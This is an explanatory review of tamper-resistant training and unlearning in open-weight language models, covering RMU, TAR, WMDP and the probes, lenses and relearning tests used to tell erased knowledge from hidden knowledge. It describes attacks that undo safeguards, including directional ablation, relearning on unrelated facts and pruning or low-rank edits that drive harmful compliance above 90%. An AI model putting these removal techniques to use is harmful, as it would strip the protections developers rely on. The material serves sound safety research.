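# What tamper-resistant training changes inside a language model

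## What is tamper-resistant training, and how can one see what it changed?

Tamper-resistant training is a family of methods that developers apply to a language model before publishing its weights, to make it hard for people who download the model to restore abilities the developers wanted removed. These abilities are mostly expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, along with a general readiness to answer harmful requests. In most published tests, researchers attack the defended model and record what it can do afterwards. Fewer studies use tools that inspect the network's internal computations to find out what happened to the knowledge itself.

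### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large arithmetic function. Its weights are the numbers that define the function. Even the smaller models that researchers use for this work have several billion weights, which stay the same whatever text a user types. The activations, or representations, are the intermediate numbers that the function computes as it turns a particular input into an output. A defence changes the weights, but developers often state its aim in terms of activations.

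Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which appears in several studies of defences, has 32. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it, so every token has a running sum of contributions from all the layers it has passed through, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this sum by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

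Training sets a model's weights through many repeated steps. In each step, the training program runs the model on some text, measures how badly the model predicted it, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly. Fine-tuning continues this procedure from a finished model on a smaller and more specific body of text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term both for updates to all the weights and for methods that need less computation, such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It also counts the training developers use to make models safe as fine-tuning. Teaching a model to refuse is therefore the same kind of operation as teaching it to stop refusing, but with different data.

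Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to undo its protective training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download, and notes that a developer can't reverse the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively sycophantic. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Users can also switch off any filter that comes with a downloaded model, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. The developer's only remaining protection is whatever training has put into the weights, and the *International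 AI Safety Report 2026* lists undoing that training among the ways malicious users can repurpose an open model.

### Refusing, forgetting and resisting

In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and trains it until it declines them. The training objective scores only the model's output and does not measure whether the model could have answered.

Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. The developer picks a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should behave as before. The best-studied method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards one random vector while its activations on other text stay where they were.

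Tamper-resistant training aims to keep a model's safeguards working even after an attacker modifies its published weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still does well on a safety measure after a broad range of strong attacks. They limit the attacker's computing budget to something like 500 steps of fine-tuning, because someone who could afford a large share of the original training cost could build an unprotected model from scratch. They also note that a developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, so the model must also be required to stay useful. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail.

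Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, also require that the defended model still learn harmless tasks as easily as the original did. Refusal training and unlearning do not usually include this condition. The paper's method, RepNoise, pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer.

These categories overlap in practice. TAR hardens a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which may be refusal or unlearning. RMU is harder to classify. One of its developers, commenting on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note on the method's internal workings, wondered whether to call it unlearning or robust refusal. The doubt is reasonable, because "unlearning" describes the developer's goal, and finding out whether the model forgot anything requires inspecting the trained model.

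No existing method resists tampering for long. Papers that propose defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues report that in tests by other teams, the best defence held up for several hundred steps. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make undoing it laborious.

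### What the WMDP benchmark measures

Most of the studies measure how much hazardous knowledge a model shows, usually with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published alongside RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

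The benchmark is a proxy because a public list of dangerous questions and answers would itself be dangerous. Its writers instead asked about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous kind, and experts removed anything sensitive. To check that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge, the team kept back 122 biology questions that it judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the proxy to measure recall of facts, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can combine facts into a working plan. The team also warns that a high score does not make a model dangerous.

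Zephyr-7B, the open model defended in many of these studies, starts at 65.5% on the biology questions but only 42.9% on the computer security ones. Chance is 25%, so the model can fall about 40 points in biology but only about 18 in computer security, and a loss or recovery of five points is a larger share of the range in computer security. A model may score 25% because it lacks the knowledge or because its processing has broken down on that subject. To see whether the damage extends to other subjects, researchers usually also report a score on MMLU, a general test with roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

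### Erased, hidden or moved

When a defended model's score on WMDP drops to chance, the knowledge may be gone from the network. It may also be intact but blocked from reaching the output, or the training may have left it in another place or form that the usual methods don't detect.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use a toy case to show how strict a standard erasure is. The model is a single number that starts at 0 and is also the model's output. The fact to be learned is a label, either +1 or −1, and training on it moves the number a little way towards the label. The model then trains on harmless examples whose correct answer is 0, and each of these shrinks the number by a constant factor. With a step size of 0.1, fifty harmless examples reduce its magnitude to about 0.0005. A behavioural test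 would then find an output of practically zero whichever label was used in training, but the number's sign still gives the label exactly. If the developer had instead filtered the fact out of the training data, the number would be 0 and no inspection could recover the label, so only filtering counts as erasure here.

The standard example of hidden knowledge comes from RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares how models answer a question about how a compact instruction mode in ARM processors affects exploit writing. The original model explains what the mode is, while the defended model produces broken sentence fragments. When the researchers stop the defended model from adding one vector to its residual stream, it describes the mode coherently again. The same intervention recovers a good part of the lost WMDP score, but not all of it, so the disruption was hiding some of the knowledge,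 and it is unclear what happened to the rest.

Something similar can happen in the network's final stage, which turns activations into words. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that this stage can become insensitive to a fact while the layers below it still encode the fact as before. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) produces a version of this in a tiny artificial network, where a useful signal survives just below the threshold at which a unit switches on, and resetting a single number to its earlier value partly exposes it. The network's features are known in advance, and according to the paper, language models may not follow the same dynamics.

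To picture knowledge that has moved, imagine that the original model marks the correct option of a biology question along one direction of its activations in layer 12, and that after the defence it does so along a different direction in layer 20. Someone who checks only the original location will conclude that the knowledge is gone. Attention layers provide an exact example of a change of form. There, the model multiplies one set of numbers, the queries, by another, the keys. If a developer makes all the queries eight times larger and all the keys eight times smaller, every product stays the same, and so does the model's behaviour. But the weights are different, and Rosati and colleagues found that further training from them proceeds at a different speed.

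The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, at which training has weakened the internal trace of the knowledge without removing it. A single defence may also have mixed effects, removing some facts from a model and only suppressing others.

Whether the knowledge is hidden or erased matters when deciding whether to release a model. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk remaining after release depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training, and that developers should choose among full release, restricted or staged release, and no release according to that risk. If the knowledge is only hidden, an attacker may be able to restore it cheaply without knowing any biology, and the developer's benchmark scores would no longer apply. If it is erased, the attacker has to supply it, either in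 training data or in documents given to the model with the question. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle the data would be. Because computing is that cheap, an erased model may be protected mainly by the attacker's need to find the data. Developers also cannot try every attack before release, and one team that succeeds afterwards can republish the model with its safeguards removed for everyone else to use. Evidence about whether the knowledge was hidden or erased helps developers judge the risk from attacks that no one has tried.

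### The instruments

The simplest way to compare two models is to subtract one's weights from the other's and measure the size of the difference in each layer. This shows where training changed the weights, but not what the changes do. In the example of the queries and keys, the difference is large even though the models behave identically. In the RepNoise paper, Rosati and colleagues measured such differences but acknowledged that they could not be certain what the changes meant. They then repeated the defence with groups of layers frozen to see which layers it needed.

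One can also compare the two models' activations on the same text. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that after unlearning, activations in the first two-thirds of the layers pointed in almost the same direction as before, and diverged only in the later layers. The paper presents this as evidence that the sensitive knowledge was still largely in place. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because two vectors can be very similar overall and still differ in a small component that carried a fact.

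A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer. To test for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP questions to pick the right option out of four, and tested them on the other half. The RepNoise team trained probes on an easier task, classifying whether a text was harmful. A model can recognise a dangerous subject without having any answers about it, so the two kinds of probe can give different results without contradicting each other. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to read, though the model may not use it. If a probe fails, that is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a different or more complex classifier might have succeeded.

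The logit lens, which needs no training, multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, to rank possible next tokens. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). It fits the view, set out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), that each layer refines a provisional prediction of the next token. It can show the layer at which a defended model stops favouring harmful words. But *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

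The logit lens is particularly unreliable in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that readings there consist mostly of very common tokens, and notes that middle layers may encode information along different directions from the last one. In some models the lens hardly works at all. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction was often just the input token. The tuned lens corrects for this with a small learned translation at each layer. Defended models are even harder to read, because a defence that shifts the activations can spoil the reading while the knowledge is still there.

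Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which a set of activations varies most, so researchers can plot activations with thousands of dimensions in just two. If harmful and harmless texts form separate clusters, the model distinguishes them. The model may still distinguish them when the clusters overlap, because the plot shows only the largest variation and the difference may lie along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. If a defence has added one very large vector, the plot is likely to show mostly the effect of that vector.

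Unlike probes, lenses and plots, which only observe a model, directional ablation changes its computation. Researchers estimate a direction, often from the average difference between two models' activations on the same prompts, remove it from the activations or the weights, and run the model again. If the lost knowledge returns, it was in the network all along and that direction was suppressing it. Researchers found the suppressed knowledge in RMU models this way. If only part of the knowledge returns, the rest may be gone, or it may be suppressed by something that a single direction does not capture.

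Finally, a relearning test measures how the benchmark score changes when the defended model is trained a little further. This test comes closest to what an attacker would do, but it is easy to get wrong. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, shows that some of these tests add substantial new information to the model, so a rising score may mean that the model learned the material during the test rather than recovered it. Fast relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, either. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that has no information about a task at release but learns it in one step, because its input already comes in a convenient form. A score that rises after training on unrelated text is better evidence of recovery, because that text could not have taught the model a hazardous subject such as virology.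 Tse and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten unrelated examples were enough to break leading unlearning methods.

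## When does a model still contain knowledge it no longer shows?

Probes, ablation and relearning tests can give different verdicts on the same defended model, partly because they look for knowledge in different senses. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a question with a short answer: does the World Health Organization (WHO) date from 1948 or 1949? After unlearning, a model may still contain the answer, 1948, in any of four senses:

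1. The model writes "1948" when someone asks.
2. It refuses or writes nonsense, but picks 1948 when the question comes in another form.
3. It fails on every form of the question, but a decoder (a separate program trained for the purpose) can read the answer from its activations.
4. No known decoder finds the answer, but the weights would have come out differently if the true year had been 1949.

Each sense of "contain" is harder to rule out than the one before it. A developer can show that a model no longer writes the answer just by asking it. Showing that the weights don't depend on the answer is much harder, because the developer would have to know what weights training would have produced if the WHO had been founded a year later. A WMDP score measures only whether the model recognizes answers in a single format, so a score at chance doesn't rule out that the knowledge would appear in another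 format or remains in the activations or weights.

### Recognising an answer without producing it

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used harmless facts to test whether a model still contains knowledge it no longer shows. They trained two copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, including one about the capital of Canada. The researchers then had a much smaller model propose candidate answers, and asked the defended models whether each one was correct, yes or no. When the true answer was among the candidates, the defended models gave it the highest score 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

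Over all 159 facts, including those where the candidate list lacked the right answer, the defended models' success rate was 83.7%, slightly below the 85.2% achieved by the small model's majority answer. An attacker would have done as well with the small model alone. The result is still evidence that the defended models contain the facts, since their scores alone determined which candidate was chosen, but it is weak evidence that the format helps an attacker. Proud and Fram had also examined some of the facts while designing the experiment.

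They saw the same split with RMU. After their deepest edits, the models ranked the true answer as the most likely continuation only 47% to 60% of the time. Ranking the candidates by the probability of "Yes" still put the true answer first for every fact in all eight runs. But all 24 RMU settings they tried damaged other abilities beyond the limits they had set, so a developer would not want to release any of these models. The result is therefore weaker evidence about RMU as people use it than about whether the knowledge is still present, because even edits too heavy to be practical left the facts recognisable.

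A third experiment, on film directors, is harder to interpret. Proud and Fram took five models with a defence meant to mislead attackers about which direction in the activations carries refusal, and removed the refusal by directional ablation. The attacked models then named the right director for 0–46% of the test questions, compared with 57–61% for a model without the defence. Yet they ranked the right director first among four for 94–99% of a different set of questions. The high figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers had kept only attacks that left recognition at 90% or higher. The attack targeted refusal, not recall, and may have damaged the models' ability to produce names.

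Asking in another language can also reveal knowledge that a model no longer shows. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 languages and reports that knowledge unlearned in one language remains accessible through many others. Script matters too, since unlearning on Hindi questions in Roman letters had little effect on questions in the native script, and vice versa.

A model can also stop producing a language while still understanding it. In 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reported an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Suppressing one French-specific feature stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. Because the intervention changes activations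 as the model runs and leaves the weights alone, it shouldn't be expected to remove the language, but someone who scored only the model's French output would have concluded that it had.

Training can also make a model stop showing knowledge it still contains. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French passages and then on English alone. Its French output dropped sharply well before the hundredth step of the English-only training, but the model kept using French context to predict English text. Its activations began to lose the difference between real and shuffled French sentences only after about a hundred steps. Until then, renewed training on French brought the language back immediately, but relearning was much weaker afterwards.

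In a second experiment, with an artificial grammar, the delay between losing the output and losing the representation was orders of magnitude longer. Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to two parts of each training step. One part suppresses the output and always pushes the weights in the same direction, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. The other part, which erodes the representation, is random and partly cancels itself out, so its effect grows only with the square root of that number. If this is right, making the steps a tenth as large should delay the loss of output tenfold and the loss of representation a hundredfold, and the curves for three step sizes fitted that pattern. Unlearning methods target the unwanted material directly instead of leaving it out of the training data, so the timing may not carry over to them.

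Even undefended models can recognise some facts that they cannot produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point, and as known only if the model answered four questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Reversed questions were harder when the models had to write the answer, but generally no harder when they could choose it from a list. A gap in a defended model is therefore informative only when compared with the gap in the original model, as Proud and Fram do for geography. Calderon and colleagues also found that when reasoning models were allowed to reason,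 they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. A developer who tests a defended model only on immediate answers may therefore miss much of the knowledge it still contains.

### Reading an answer from the activations

A model's activations can favour a correct answer that the model almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows a fact by pairing right answers with wrong ones and taking the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear classifier trained on its activations. Across three undefended open models and about 1,700 questions, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, with the classifier than with the best output-based score. For 9% of the questions, the classifier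 ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts.

The general measure of what activations reveal is mutual information. If Y is the answer to a question and Z the activations the question produces, then

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the activations and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely options, H(Y) is 2 bits. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns a decoder's error rate e into a lower bound. For four options, I(Y;Z) is at least 2 − h(e) − e·log₂3 bits, where h(e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability e. A decoder that is right 60% of the time guarantees about 0.4 bits. One that is right 25% of the time guarantees 0 bits, so its result is compatible with any amount of information, including the full 2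 bits.

The meaning of Y also matters. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses the same quantity to audit unlearned models, but there Y is whether a text belonged to the forget set. A decoder might read that from a model that had lost every fact in the text.

I(Y;Z) overstates what the model knows because it puts no limit on the decoder. The activations encode the words "founding year of the WHO", so a decoder that contained an encyclopedia could recover 1948 from them even if the model had never learned the date. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem with intercepted messages in code. In theory the messages carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are of little use to anyone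 who can't.

Their remedy is to fix in advance a family of allowed decoders, written 𝒱, and to count only what the best member of the family can extract. Each decoder assigns probabilities to the possible answers and pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. H_𝒱(Y|Z) is the lowest average penalty any decoder in the family can reach when it sees the activations, and H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest it can reach without them. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

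I_𝒱(Z→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|Z).

Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the answer is "yes" exactly when the two are equal. The activations determine the answer completely, so I(Y;Z) is 1 bit. A linear decoder can only weight the two numbers and add them. Its average penalty is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 50% every time, so the usable information for linear decoders is zero. A decoder that multiplies the two numbers gets the whole bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can hold much information of which little is usable, if it encodes that information in a highly nonlinear form.

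A linear probe's success is stronger evidence that a model still contains knowledge than its failure is that the knowledge is gone. If the activations were independent of the answer, no decoder of any kind could reliably beat chance on new questions.

Computation can raise usable information, although it can never raise mutual information. For example, decrypting a message makes it readable without adding to its content. Transformer layers also perform computation, so a probe that fails at layer 10 may succeed at layer 20. Fine-tuning changes that computation, and may make an answer readable again without supplying it.

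### When the weights depend on a fact

Activations exist only for a particular input, and a fact that no tested input brings up may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger therefore define removal without reference to any input or decoder. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure, so that U(θ) is the defended model. The procedure has fully removed the answer Y if and only if

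I(U(θ);Y) = 0.

This looks odd for a finished model, because its weights are fixed and so is the year the WHO began. Information is normally a property of random variables, not of one set of weights, as Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) acknowledge in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, which proposes a related condition for image classifiers. To introduce randomness, suppose a coin toss decides whether the WHO began in 1948 or 1949, and every text in the training data agrees with the result. A developer trains a model on those texts, applies U, and gives the weights to an observer who doesn't know how the coin landed.

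The coin holds one bit. Without unlearning, an observer can ask the model for the year and get the whole bit. If the unlearning is perfect, both worlds lead to the same distribution of possible weights. Training runs will still differ by chance, but the differences won't depend on the year, so the observer can only guess. Between these extremes, an observer who names the right year nine times in ten has at least 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. The one-number model described earlier fails this test badly because its sign reveals the full bit.

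The condition is attractive because it covers every method of extraction. If no other input carries information about Y, processing the weights cannot add any, whether through prompting, probing or fine-tuning. Golatkar and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for an arbitrary "readout function", which includes methods that no attacker has yet thought of.

The condition also has drawbacks. A developer could meet it by setting all the weights to a constant, so it is meaningful only for a model that remains useful. It applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that it may be stricter than safety requires, since information might be safe to leave in a model if it is hard enough to reach, but they argue that people tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach. The condition also leaves open whether relearning would be slow. Nobody can measure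 the quantity directly for a language model, because that would take many full training runs in each of the two worlds.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger use an attack to estimate how much knowledge remains in the model. They collect facts that are unrelated to one another and randomly split them into two sets, T and V (unrelated to the 𝒱 of usable information). They apply the unlearning procedure to both sets. An attacker then trains the defended model on T, and the researchers test it on V. If unlearning only trained the model not to output this kind of fact, training on T may reverse that and also recover the facts in V.

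The chain rule for mutual information shows why the result is informative. Let Y now be the answer to a question in V. What the attacker has to work with is the weights and T, and together they carry

I(Y; U(θ),T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y; U(θ)|T).

When the facts are independent, T contains no information about Y, so the first term is zero. Any above-chance accuracy in the retrained model must then come from the second term, which is the information the weights contain about Y given T.

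The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and built four sets of questions. The first asks for the years of major events in the twentieth century. The second contains MMLU questions sorted into broad categories with little in common. The third is a filtered version of WMDP. The fourth asks for the randomly chosen birth years of invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Each set has five parts of 157 questions, with four parts used as T and one as V.

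The experiments covered three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set), and training on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and scoring used multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. The main results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

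RMU and gradient difference cut accuracy on the forgotten facts substantially, and training on incorrect answers cut it less. After retraining on T, accuracy on V returned close to its original level for all three methods on all three sets of facts from the original training. Deeb and Roger divided the accuracy of the retrained defended model by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining, and the ratio was at least 88% in every case. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is 83% of the way up from chance. Even when the researchers applied RMU to the historical dates so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the forgotten facts. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that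 Li and colleagues had released.

The argument fails if T teaches the model something about V. The original WMDP would have been unsuitable because some of its questions overlap. Two of them, for example, are about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so a model that trained on one would have learned the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that test a common skill, which reduced 3,260 biology and computer security questions to 785. They also checked the birthdays directly. After training on T, a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V. With 157 questions, the best of several runs could reach that score by luck, so the birthdays appear to be independent.

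The other three sets have no such check, because it requires a model that never learned the facts. Comparing the defended model with the retrained original accounts for some of the benefit of practising the question format. But a defended model might also learn from T how the question writers choose wrong options, and so improve on V even if it no longer contains the facts. Such cues could explain a gain of a few points, but are unlikely to explain a return to nearly the original score.

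The birthdays themselves gave a different result. After RMU, retraining again recovered most of the accuracy, but after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, the ratio stayed below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never learned them would score about the same. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that unlearning can reverse, while the original training stores facts more robustly. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, researchers who teach a model invented facts and then test how well it unlearns them will overrate their methods. The result also depended on details of the data. In an earlier version of the paper, a few invented names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the forgotten facts. The result changed when the researchers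 replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them.

A failure to recover V doesn't prove removal either, because a model might hide each fact separately, so that unlocking some would not unlock the rest. To try the test on selective hiding, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the facts were. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, with other birthdays as the retain set, so the layers that had learned the facts stayed unchanged. Accuracy was then 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the others, and retraining on T quickly brought the forgotten ones back to 83%. Retraining thus recovered facts that the model had hidden person by person, but the researchers expect that it could miss facts hidden in different parts of the network, such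 as one in each layer.

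## How small and how shallow are the changes made by ordinary safety training?

Ordinary safety training can change a large share of a model's weights, but whether the model refuses depends on a small part of the network. Researchers who call safety training shallow are usually referring to that small part, and they may mean any of three things: refusal depends on few directions in the activations or weights, refusal depends on few layers, or the training affects only the first few tokens of an answer. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

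Studies also differ in whether they measure the weight change itself or look for the smallest set of weights whose removal stops the model refusing. Training can change far more weights than that set contains, because many of the changes make no difference to refusal and because disabling a behaviour requires changing fewer weights than building it does.

### Rank and sparsity

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. A change to this matrix has rank one if it is the product of one column of 4,096 numbers and one row of 4,096 numbers, so that the entry in row i and column j changes by the i-th number of the column times the j-th number of the row. These 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the number of entries, describe the whole change. A rank-one change can alter all 16.8 million entries, but for any input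 vector it can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the output.

A sparse change leaves most of a matrix's entries exactly as they were. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, altering only the diagonal entries changes 0.02% of the matrix, yet this change has the full rank of 4,096 because it can affect the output in every direction. A sparse change therefore need not have low rank, and a low-rank change can alter every entry.

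Almost every change that training makes has full rank, because some noise goes in every direction. Many researchers therefore use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions divided by the squared strength of the strongest. A change with one direction of strength 10 and 4,095 directions of strength 0.1 has rank 4,096 but a stable rank of about 1.4.

### How much the weights change

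Developers usually teach a chat model to refuse along with everything else it learns. The model first learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning or preference training then teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference training.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94% of the weights, while reinforcement learning and preference training changed only 4–31.5%, ignoring differences below a hundred-thousandth. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained with DPO, 81.4% of the weights stayed the same, but the changes were spread over nearly all the matrices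 in every layer, and their average rank was 99.8% of the maximum. Some of these models were trained on mathematics and others for general helpfulness, so the figures don't show how much of the change is responsible for refusal.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, come closer to isolating refusal. They trained a 14-billion-weight reasoning model only on harmful requests paired with refusals. When all the weights could change, the change had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. They then repeated the training with LoRA, allowing only a rank-one addition to each feed-forward matrix. The model became about as safe as it had with full training and kept more of its reasoning ability, so one direction per matrix was enough to teach it to refuse.

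This rank-one result concerns a third quantity, the smallest change that is enough to install refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested refusal on direct harmful questions but not on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. The small update lost its advantage when they started from an ordinary instruction-following model instead of a reasoning model.

A low-rank change can still be large. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that low-rank safety training moved the weights further than full training did but changed the activations on harmless inputs less. The paper's explanation is that the low-rank change was nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the model's existing weights. Their overlap was typically below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with more than 0.4 for full training.

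The strongest directions of the change from base model to safety-trained model seem to be ones along which any training has a large effect. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned the safety-trained models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along the strongest directions of the original safety change. Those directions made both kinds of fine-tuning more effective than random directions did. When the researchers instead removed those directions from a model fine-tuned on a mixture of the two, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. If the original change were mainly about safety, its strongest directions should have mattered more for harmful behaviour than for mathematics. A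 smaller component specific to refusal could still exist, but researchers would have to search for it by its effect on refusal, not its size.

### The weights that refusal depends on

The best-known search of that kind dates from 2024. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-chat that serve refusal but not usefulness. They gave each weight w an importance score,

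|w · ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the model's error in predicting a given response. The score estimates how much the error would change if w were set to zero. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.06. Each weight received one score for refusals of harmful requests and another for answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers took the weights that ranked high for refusals and discarded those that also ranked high for ordinary answers. This set difference is essential to the method. If a tenth of the weights ranked high for refusal, for instance, and seven in ten of those ranked high for ordinary answers too, 3% of all the weights would remain.

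Their other method, ActSVD, works with directions instead of single weights. For each matrix W, it finds the output directions that account for most of what the matrix produces during refusals, and does the same for ordinary answers. If Π_s is the projection that keeps only the refusal directions and Π_u the one that keeps only the directions for ordinary answers, the part to remove is

ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W.

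This is what W contributes to refusals at right angles to what it contributes to ordinary answers.

Removing either less than 3% of the weights or fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%) raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. The first percentage counts weights and the second counts ranks, so they aren't directly comparable. A rank-100 change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 819,000 numbers to describe, or about 5% of the matrix's entries.

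The edited models mostly remained useful, though by a loose standard. The unedited 7-billion-weight model averaged 0.58 on six reading and reasoning tests, and the researchers looked for edits that kept it above 0.5. Guessing would score about 0.38, because three of the tests offer two options and three usually offer four. An edited model at 0.5 has therefore lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. Some edits did much better, including a rank edit that left the average at 0.58 while the model complied with 71% of requests in normal use and more than 90% under adversarial conditions. Without the set difference, removing the highest-scoring refusal weights reduced accuracy to about 0.35, no better than guessing, apparently because the weights that matter most for writing a refusal also matter for writing in general.

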